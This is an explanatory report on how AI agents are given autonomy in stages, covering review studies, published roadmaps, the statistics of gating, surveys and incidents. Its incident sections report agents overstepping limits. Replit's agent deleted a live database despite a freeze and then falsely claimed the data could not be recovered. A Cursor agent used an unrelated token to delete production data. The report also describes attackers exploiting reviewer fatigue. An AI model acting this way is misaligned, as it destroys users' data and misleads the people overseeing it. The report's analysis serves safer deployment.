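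An agent may also need different autonomy ratings for different tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a Chinese team that used agents throughout the development of a language model. Nine core contributors each rated the agents' autonomy on a five-level scale for 11 kinds of work. The team settled on L4 for running experiments and for deployment, L3 for seven other kinds of work, and L2 for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm. Only one of the 99 individual ratings was L5. The contributors were judging their own workflow, but a single overall rating of L3 would have hidden where the agents were most independent and where they needed the most direction.

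The rule that a level belongs to the feature in use also applies to agents. A retailer could let its agent settle claims for lost parcels at L4 but handle complaints about injuries at L1. It would still need to consider the system as a whole. In ExxonMobil's data-repair system, each specialist agent is at C3, but together they can pursue a broader goal and reach C4. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives a riskier example, in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, although none could do all three alone.

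### The handover problem

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make people worse at the job it leaves them. When a machine does the routine work, its operators become supervisors and lose the practice they need to step in effectively. They usually have to step in when something unusual has happened, so they face hard cases with little recent practice.

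The middle levels of a scale are the most exposed to this problem, because people there no longer do most of the work but are still expected to step in when the agent fails. For example, a retailer might rely on employees to settle the 2% of claims that its agent can't. After a year without handling ordinary claims, those employees may no longer know what a normal one looks like.

Office agents can give people more time to take over than cars can. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* notes that a Level 3 driver may get only a few seconds' warning. A refund agent can leave a claim open until the next day. The extra time makes a good handover possible, but it doesn't restore lost skills or ensure that the person taking over reads the file.

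A company could also skip the middle levels. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that a well-built T4 system with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system that depends on an unreliable person. Skipping them suits issuing capped refunds better than managing whole accounts, where software limits can't reliably catch harmful combinations of permitted actions.

### How well do people check an agent's work?

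*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent fault that passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

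Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 faults they failed to fix. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants seemed to pay closer attention only briefly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. Across the whole experiment, participants fixed about the same share of silent faults before a visible failure as after it.

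Faults were also far more common in this experiment than they would be with a good agent, and people may be even less watchful when faults are rare. On the other hand, participants had no long-term responsibility for the code, so professionals reviewing their own company's software might take more care.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This somewhat supports using review times as evidence of real oversight, but part of the difference was probably time spent repairing the fault after finding it.

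Asking people to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, so safety is greatest when the agent refers only some of its actions for review. Suppose 5 of an agent's 500 daily actions are harmful. A tired reviewer who sees all 500 and catches a fifth of the harmful ones will stop one. If a filter sends the reviewer only 25 actions, including four of the harmful ones, a fresher reviewer who catches 80% of those will stop about three.

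Careful reviewers don't always agree on what is risky either. In the same study, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions with an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A retailer would therefore need to tell its employees which actions to reject, as well as ask them to pay attention.

An agent's accuracy alone doesn't show how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Two refund agents with the same error rate could therefore need quite different numbers of staff.

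In responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. Attackers could also exploit fatigue by flooding a reviewer with requests or giving a dangerous action a harmless-looking summary.

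Osmani describes how OpenAI's Codex can pass some approvals to a separate reviewing agent. People can then focus on fewer decisions, but the reviewing agent may miss the same problems as the first agent.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to test reviewers, training them to read AI output critically, and choosing reviewers with the right expertise. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support choosing experts. They also suggest that planted errors would have to be frequent to keep reviewers alert, although occasional ones could still show whether anyone was checking.

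The paper also recommends moving people between assisted and unassisted work, which would address Bainbridge's concern about lost skills. A retailer might have its employees settle one refund claim in twenty without the agent. This would take some extra time, but they would still know how to handle a difficult claim when the agent passed them one.

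## What staged roadmaps have been proposed, and what moves an agent up a stage?

A staged roadmap sets the order for granting an agent the levels of an autonomy scale and, ideally, the conditions the agent must meet before each move up. The roadmaps published so far describe their stages much more clearly than these conditions.

### From proposing to acting alone

Companies often begin by having an agent propose actions while a person makes the decisions. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, calls this shadow mode and makes it the first stage of "graduated trust". In the second stage, the agent acts but waits for approval before doing anything consequential. In the third, it acts alone within limited permissions. A possible fourth stage lets it set its own subgoals.

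In shadow mode, the retailer's agent would record a decision on each refund claim while an employee settled it. The comparison is fairest if the employee decides before seeing the agent's answer. The agent would then issue refunds with approval, and later issue those under $200 without it. These three steps change who approves and carries out a known task. At the fourth step, the agent would decide what the task is. For example, it might conclude that late deliveries cause most complaints and spend the month trying to reduce them.

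GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, widened its use of coding agents in phases. According to IMDA, GovTech began in October 2025 with its own employees, whom it could train. They could use the agents only on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and a list of approved connections, and testers attacked the safeguards. The second phase, which was beginning in May 2026, extends access to other government agencies and then to contractors. IMDA describes the safeguards GovTech prepared for this phase but gives no error rate the agents had to meet.

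### Four roadmaps and their missing thresholds

Cheng and colleagues, at Stanford University and the software company Inquiryon, published a four-stage framework in October 2026. An assisted agent provides analysis while people decide. A collaborative agent plans and works with people. Under supervised autonomy, the agent carries out limited tasks alone, but people review its work and it refers some cases to them. Under governed autonomy, it has more independence within written policies and auditable limits. Every stage includes logging, human intervention and the ability to reverse changes.

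Much of the framework's detail concerns what an agent may do within a stage. A "hard" rule blocks an action or sends it to a person, for example when an agent tries to read a file of passwords. A "soft" rule raises a warning, which another model can assess in context. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework in production.

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, its author, describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to only observing, based on Feng and colleagues' scale. It recommends starting with experienced users, secure tools or low-risk systems and gradually adding others, but doesn't tell companies to move through the four levels in order. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance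 Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown employees five stages of progress towards AI that could outperform people. The stages measure capability, so reaching one doesn't give an agent any new permissions.

| Roadmap | Stages | Status | Evidence for moving up |
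|---|---|---|---|
| Alenezi, June 2026 | Shadow mode; checkpoints; bounded autonomy | Position paper | Not specified |
| Cheng and colleagues, October 2026 | Assisted; collaborative; supervised autonomy; governed autonomy | Academic proposal | "Demonstrated reliability", alignment and operational safety |
| IMDA, January 2026, updated in May | No fixed ladder; gradual additions of users, tools and systems | Voluntary government guidance | Testing before release and monitoring afterwards |
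| OpenAI, 2024 | Chatbots; reasoners; agents; innovators; organisations | Internal progress list | No published threshold |

None of the four roadmaps specifies a failure rate, a number of trial cases or a period of safe use that would justify moving an agent up a stage. A deployment described in IMDA's guide has the same gap. At Stability Solutions, a software company, employees vet every outside message before it reaches the company's public-facing agent. The company expects this check to become unnecessary as the agent improves, but IMDA reports no test for deciding when.

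As Alenezi points out, a 94% success rate may be acceptable in one setting and useless in another, so there is good reason not to set one threshold for everybody. A roadmap could still require each company to write down its own threshold before a trial begins, so that managers can't choose one afterwards to fit the results.

### What should a gate measure?

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, calls the right tools in the right order, and copes with errors and unusual cases. It also recommends that companies run each test several times.

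Measuring only whether an agent completes its tasks can miss serious problems. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need, which a count of completed forms would not have revealed. The agent's recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use all the information it had.

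Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability a company requires should rise with the agent's autonomy. Suppose a retailer's agent gets 1% of 1,000 daily claims wrong and reviewers catch nine in ten of its mistakes, so one mistake a day reaches a customer. If the retailer removes the reviewers, the agent's error rate must fall to 0.1% to keep that number the same. It must fall further if the retailer also lets the agent make larger payments.

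The Princeton researchers also treat safety as a hard constraint, so better average performance can't offset any decline in it. The retailer could therefore tolerate a few slightly wrong amounts at its gate but stop the trial after one payment to a stranger's account.

A low correction rate can mean that the agent is good or that the employees reviewing its work approve it by reflex. MDDI warns that people tend to over-trust a system that has been reliable in the past. The retailer could have a second employee settle a random sample of the same claims without seeing the agent's answers, which would give an error rate that doesn't depend on how carefully the first employee read them.

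### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an agent fails on each case with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, a clean record rules out any failure rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. An agent with no failures in *n* cases therefore has a failure rate below about 3/*n*.

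| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 100 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 8 years |

A retailer with a modest number of claims can test for failures that happen once in a thousand cases, but it can hardly test for those that happen once in a hundred thousand. It has to control the rarest failures in other ways, such as having the harness cap payments.

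The same reasoning applies when a gate allows some failures. One possible gate for the refund agent was three months in which employees corrected fewer than one draft in a thousand. At 100 drafts a day, that is about 9,000 drafts. Eight corrections would pass this gate, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.6 in a thousand. The retailer could allow no more than three corrections if it wanted to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a thousand.

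Allowing a few failures over a longer trial is often better than allowing none over a shorter one, because the longer trial is less likely to reject a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 3,000 cases is three times as good as the standard, yet it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. It has a 65% chance of passing a 9,000-case trial that allows three failures, though that trial takes three months instead of one.

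The retailer must also set the number of cases in advance. If it restarts the count after each failure and waits for 3,000 clean cases in a row, even an agent that fails once in a thousand cases will eventually pass, after an average of about 19,000 cases, or a little over six months. Someone who didn't know about the earlier failures would mistake the final run for strong evidence.

### Why the count needs a stable set of tasks

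These figures apply only if future cases resemble the ones in the trial. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 claims correctly in autumn, all from people with an order number. In January, a tenth of claims come from gift recipients who have no order number. If the agent gets one in ten of these wrong, its overall failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the limit the trial seemed to establish. The retailer can prevent this by limiting the agent to claims with an order number and sending the rest to employees.

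A retailer can't keep the mix of cases constant for an agent told to "keep customers happy". The agent may spend March apologising for late deliveries and April designing discounts, and a thousand successful apologies provide almost no evidence about whether its discounts will work. The agent's choices also change which cases come next. For example, generous discounts may attract customers who complain in order to get one.

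Even when the agent deals with thousands of customers, their outcomes may all depend on one decision. If results for different customers have a correlation of only 0.01, the effective-votes formula implies that 3,000 accounts provide as much evidence as about 97 independent ones. Even with no failures, the retailer could rule out only failure rates above roughly 3%. The correlation could be much higher if every customer gets the same discount.

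The retailer could instead judge whole plans. Suppose the agent writes one customer-service plan each quarter and experts approve every plan after seeing its results. Twenty approved plans in a row would take five years and would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 14%. The model inside the agent would probably have changed several times by then, and the experts might not have agreed on what counted as a failure.

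### Freedom based on checking and undoing

A company that can't prove its agent rarely fails can still limit the damage from failures. The software company Dayos does this by sorting its IT requests into tiers by severity, reversibility and ease of checking. In the most automated tier, the employee who made the request confirms the agent's proposed fix. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a sample of cases, using a record of how the agent classified each request and how confident it was.

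Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, applies a similar rule to single actions. By default, it can read files without asking. Permission to edit them lasts for one session, while permission for a particular command can be permanent within a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask again. Users can loosen these settings for a low-risk project, such as an internal documentation site.

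Such rules are practical because a developer can apply them before the agent has a long record. But they depend on correctly judging which actions people can undo. Dayos's most automated tier, whose actions IMDA describes as fully reversible, includes requests for access to systems. If the agent gives the wrong person access the day after an audit, almost two weeks could pass before the next one. The company could then remove the access, but it couldn't undo anything the person had read or copied.

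Feng and colleagues propose a more formal system of autonomy certificates. A developer would submit an "autonomy case" to an outside body, with evidence that an agent operates at or below a certain autonomy level in a given environment. The body would assess the evidence and issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would apply to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and environment.

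Certificates could help companies that deal with other firms' agents know in advance how independently each agent may act. They would also keep developers from being the only judges of their own products. The outside body would still have to choose a threshold, which Feng and colleagues leave open. A certificate that depends on the exact model could also expire quickly, because developers often replace their models.

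### When should an agent lose autonomy?

An agent that passes a gate can become less reliable without any change to its own software. Alenezi distinguishes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs change, as when the retailer starts selling furniture and receives claims unlike any in the trial. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, as when a new policy extends the refund period from 30 days to 60. The model's provider may also update it. Alenezi concludes that an agent has no stable final state and needs permanent monitoring.

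IMDA recommends that companies decide in advance what will trigger a review, such as a new model or tool, a change in the business, unusual behaviour, worse performance or new legal requirements. A small change to the instructions may need only a light review, whereas a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. Serious alerts might stop the agent until a person has examined the problem. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default.

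Some permissions can expire automatically. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues credentials that specify which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Special hardware blocks anything outside these limits. The credentials cover only one payroll cycle, so the agent loses its authority unless the director renews it.

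IMDA gives no failure rate at which an agent should lose autonomy, but a company can calculate one. An agent that fails once in a thousand cases has about a 2% chance of failing four or more times in any block of 1,000. The retailer could return to approving every refund whenever a block contains four or more failures. At 100 claims a day, an agent that still met the standard would trigger this rule by chance about once every 17 months. That is a small burden for catching a real decline, since employees would only have to approve refunds for a few weeks while someone investigated.

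Moving an agent down should therefore take much less evidence than moving it up. A single payment to a stranger is enough to move it down. The rule works only if people can take over, so the retailer needs to keep enough trained employees to handle the claims.

### Should any agent reach the last stage?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue against the last stage, full autonomy, which they define as an agent being able to write and run its own code without constraints set by its developers. They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews went to their stations before people compared different warning systems and recognised the error.

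The incident is a good argument for independent checks and for giving a person the power to stop an irreversible action. It is weaker evidence that people must approve every step of ordinary work, where a mistake does far less harm and somebody can often correct it.

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released for public consultation, takes a similar position on control. The 37-page draft aims to keep people in control of highly capable AI, and Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, September 2026, "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control"). It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft covers only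 Microsoft's own models, and the company had not yet used it in training.

Microsoft's ranking implies that a company that wants human control has to count a proper refusal as a success when it sets a gate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 customers ask for refunds that the policy forbids. One agent refers all 20 to an employee, and another finds a way to pay them. Both settle the other 980 claims on their own. If the gate counts only claims settled without help, the agent that paid the forbidden refunds scores 100% and the one that referred them scores 98%.

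Constant supervision is expensive and may not work. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and reviewers who must approve everything grow tired. Approving 1,000 refunds a day at two minutes each takes about 33 hours of work, which costs about $830 at $25 an hour. If the agent makes one mistake in a thousand and no refund exceeds $200, perfect reviewers would save the retailer at most $200 a day. The same reviews would be well worth their cost if each payment were $50,000.

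Delay also has drawbacks. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires. IMDA reports that it cut a task that had typically taken more than 100 hours of manual work to 15 minutes, so waiting for a stricter gate would have prolonged a lot of tedious work. Delay can also mean more mistakes. If the retailer's employees get five claims in a thousand wrong and its agent would get one wrong, a month's delay at 100 claims a day means 12 extra mistakes. The retailer needs a trial to learn those rates, and it can run one in shadow mode, where the agent can't pay anybody.

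The "governed autonomy" that Cheng and colleagues propose keeps policies, logs and human intervention even at the highest stage. Mitchell and colleagues oppose unconstrained autonomy, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

Letting an agent set its own subgoals, even within limits, is harder to justify. Nobody can yet estimate its failure rate from a few thousand cases, and the harm from a bad plan may take months to appear. A person can approve a quarterly plan in an afternoon, which takes far less time than approving every refund, so keeping people in charge of goals gives up relatively little of the benefit.

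## How much freedom do deployed agents get, and what has gone wrong?

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and found that 68% of deployed agents with a reported number of steps ran at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 concerned agents in full or pilot use, and the percentages are based on the 60 of those that gave a number of steps. The study also included interviews with the teams behind 20 agents.

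In 16 of the 20 case studies, the teams also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the overall plan. Only one of the 20 agents explored freely, and its developers confined it to an isolated test environment with automatic checks.

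Some teams restricted permissions as well. One agent that investigated faults in live systems could read data and write bug reports, but engineers made the repairs. Teams often released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were nearby.

These precautions resemble the early stages of the published roadmaps. But 15 of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, live comparisons between versions and monitoring, so they had good control over their agents but little standardised evidence for deciding when to relax it. Research prototypes ran for many more steps than deployed agents, which suggests that developers often reduce an agent's freedom when they deploy it.

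Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and events, and companies chose whether to take part, so teams whose agents failed are probably under-represented. Even in a random sample of 60, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The data end in November 2025 and so don't cover any models released in 2026.

### Approval declines with experience

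Anthropic's February 2026 study used records of actual use rather than developers' descriptions. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before pausing. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggested that new users and a return to narrower work tasks after the holidays might explain the decline.

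By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

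Growing trust may explain only part of the increase. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. They may also have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder tasks.

Claude Code's use within Anthropic provides better evidence that an agent's freedom can grow with its performance. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded.

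In other companies' software, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The true figures may be lower, because the Claude model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. In Claude Code, the agent partly made up for the lower human involvement by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

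In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That figure doesn't measure how closely they supervised the agent.

### What companies say they allow

A survey by the technology news site VentureBeat suggests that companies became more cautious in the summer of 2026. The survey asked whether companies let agents change live systems after passing automated tests, without human review. Among respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents, the share that allowed some such changes, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Only 32% already allowed them in August, and only for particular low-risk agents or changes. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable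 future rose from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that used autonomous agents. VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of its readers and panel members each month. The August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but the share also fell among such people, from 88% to 61%.

The share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which suggests that the two groups differed in other ways, since companies seldom adopt new tools that quickly. The July figure may also have been unusually high. Machine Learning Times, which republished VentureBeat's earlier results, puts the June share at two-thirds, although that figure may include organisations without autonomous agents. The fall is a sign of caution among some technology buyers, but its size is very uncertain.

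Larger surveys also found many companies keeping agents under supervision. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks (Fortune, 2025). An automation company and Amazon's cloud division sponsored the survey. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, June 2026) described a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology professionals. Their use of agents had risen sharply in a year, but most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy. In a survey by the software company Riverbed, 90% planned to pursue autonomous IT, but 77% required human approval (The Agile Brand Guide, *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT*, 2026).

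Two surveys from late 2026 suggest that AI agents have been given more freedom than organizations can control. Over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, while 87% said their controls needed to work better, according to Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026). In a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by the consulting firm EY and Oxford Economics, 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). The surveys asked different people different questions, so their results can't be combined into a trend.

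### Replit and the shared database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

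Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the database to an earlier state. This was false, and he recovered the data himself.

The model ran destructive commands, against instructions, after database queries had returned nothing, and it gave false information about the chance of recovery. The commands did so much damage because the app used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. An agent that should have been experimenting on test data could delete customer records. The freeze was also only an instruction to the model, and SaaStr says nobody could have enforced it on Replit's system.

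Separate test and live databases would have prevented the loss, and Replit's chief executive announced them within three days. Replit says the agent can no longer modify the live database and can read it only through a read-only copy. The same model error would now damage only test data.

Structural changes, such as a deleted column, can still reach the live database when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so this protection depends on the user understanding the warning.

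In the roadmaps' terms, Replit had given the agent late-stage access before the agent had passed any gate. SaaStr reached a similar conclusion and recommended that agents start with minimal permissions and gain more as they prove reliable.

### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, it had a coding agent working in its staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. In Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder describes what happened:

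1. The agent found that some login details didn't match.
2. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. It searched for a token, a code that authorises commands, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It used the token to send a deletion command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the live database and its backups, and the agent deleted both in nine seconds. When customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, the cloud company, later recovered all the data, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

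Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and the project's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. The agent also didn't check whether the volume belonged only to the staging environment. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed. The model produced this explanation after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. He says Railway didn't offer tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab says it did, but admits that "the path of least resistance" gave users more access than they needed. People using Railway's website had 48 hours to undo a deletion, while commands sent by software took effect immediately.

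Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer reported in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that they had deleted the wrong live volume, and an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. So the lack of an undo period was dangerous whether or not an agent was involved.

A token that worked only for web addresses, or only in the staging environment, would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, and so would running the agent where it couldn't read unrelated files. Human approval would have been less reliable, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and a reviewer would have had to recognise it as the live one.

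A week later, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour undo period for deletions by software. The undo period would have made the mistake much easier to repair but wouldn't have prevented it. It also doesn't limit what a token can do, and it helps only if somebody notices the deletion within two days.

PocketOS had given the agent a task suited to an early stage, since work in a test environment shouldn't affect customers. But only the task description limited the agent to that environment. A team that sets stages by task, without also checking which files, tokens and systems the agent can reach, would have missed the problem.

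### Evidence, habit and convenience

Some organisations follow something like a staged roadmap. Pan and colleagues found teams that began with their own employees and kept agents to fixed steps, while GovTech and Dayos have planned how and when to widen access. The August survey suggests that some companies will postpone autonomy when they don't trust their tests. Among respondents whose organisations tested AI before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass those tests and then fail a customer in the previous year.

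Other evidence suggests that agents gain freedom as users get used to them. A Claude Code user can switch on automatic approval without passing any check. The longest runs also lengthened steadily, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic treats this as a sign that the models could already handle more autonomy, but we would also expect steady growth if people were becoming used to the tool.

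A user's own experience provides some evidence of an agent's reliability, but little about rare disasters. By the 3/*n* rule, even 750 similar sessions without a serious failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 250. A user with that record could reasonably stop reviewing small edits to a test program, but should not take it as grounds for giving the agent a token that can delete a live database.

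Bad experiences don't always make companies more careful. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, which covers the July survey, reported that companies misled by a faulty evaluation were the most likely to remove people from the process. This may be because companies that use agents heavily have both more failures and more ambitious plans.

Convenience clearly contributed to both deletions. One database was simpler to set up than two, and Railway's easiest token was also its most powerful. Each company added the missing limit only after a customer had been harmed.

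The evidence for competition is weaker. Crane accuses the industry of connecting agents to live systems faster than it makes them safe, and notes that Railway had promoted its own connection for agents the day before the deletion. He had just lost his company's data and was consulting lawyers, so he was not a neutral observer. Railway's promotion shows a commercial motive, but it doesn't show that the company skipped a safeguard to keep up with a rival.

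The evidence for careful staging and the evidence for habit may partly describe different groups. Pan and colleagues mostly studied engineering teams that had designed an agent for a particular job. Lemkin was one person experimenting with a general coding tool, and PocketOS is a small company that had left a powerful token in a file. Neither had a team responsible for deciding what the agent could access.

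### The missing count of uneventful runs

The two deletions show how an agent can cause serious damage, but not how often this happens. If agents with access to live databases caused two such deletions in a year, the rate would be one in 5,000 if they had run 10,000 sessions, but one in 5 million if they had run 10 million. In the second case, people doing the same work might well have caused more. Nobody has published the number of sessions or a comparable rate for people.

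Incident databases can't show how often agents cause harm. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page summarises press reports of the deletion but doesn't count similar tasks that ended safely. Anthropic, by contrast, can count its agents' apparently irreversible actions but can't see how many of them did harm.

The number of reports also depends on publicity and on how widely agents are used. Lemkin and Crane both described their losses on social media, but a company that restores a backup may never tell anyone. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, so the number of accidents could double even if agents were no more likely to cause one.

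Incident records can also contain errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry, lists the Replit deletion as a permanent loss of data, although Lemkin recovered the data. A harm total based on such entries would count that loss as permanent.

Cloud companies could produce much better figures. Railway now holds every deleted volume for 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions agents made and how many of those customers reversed. The count would miss mistakes that nobody noticed within 48 hours, but customers could compare the reversal rate for agents with the rate for people.

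## Does a good record at one stage predict the next?

Staged deployment assumes that a system with a good record at one stage will probably do well at the next. Driverless cars provide the best-documented test of this assumption, because US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated cars and the companies publish how far their cars have driven. AI agents lack a comparable count of uneventful runs.

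### Waymo, Cruise and Tesla

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, in a small mapped area outside Phoenix. It later added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In a new city, it usually starts with an employee at the wheel, then runs driverless cars with only its own staff as passengers, and then admits the public. Members of the public couldn't ride on motorways until November 2025.

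Waymo's researchers compare its crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found that its cars had about 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury over the first 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo's figure for 127 million miles, up to September 2025, was also about 80%, and its cars had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. In February 2026, Waymo said its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles in total.

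Waymo's advantage over human drivers hardly changed while the distance grew eighteenfold and the service spread to new cities. This is good evidence that its early record predicted its later one, although the company's own staff produced the comparison. The comparison can't yet show how often the cars kill people, because about 1.2 people die per 100 million miles on US roads, so 127 million miles of ordinary driving would involve only one or two deaths.

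Even this record did not reveal every problem. In autumn 2025, school officials in Austin reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo changed its software, but the violations continued, and it issued a recall in December. The same month, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and there were so many requests at once that some cars blocked junctions while they waited.

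Cruise, a General Motors company, lost its driverless taxi service after one crash. In August 2023, California allowed it to offer paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

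Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, so Cruise's record in ordinary driving was poor evidence about the rare crash in which pulling over would injure someone further. Regulators also can't use a company's record to decide whether to approve the next stage if the company doesn't report that record fully.

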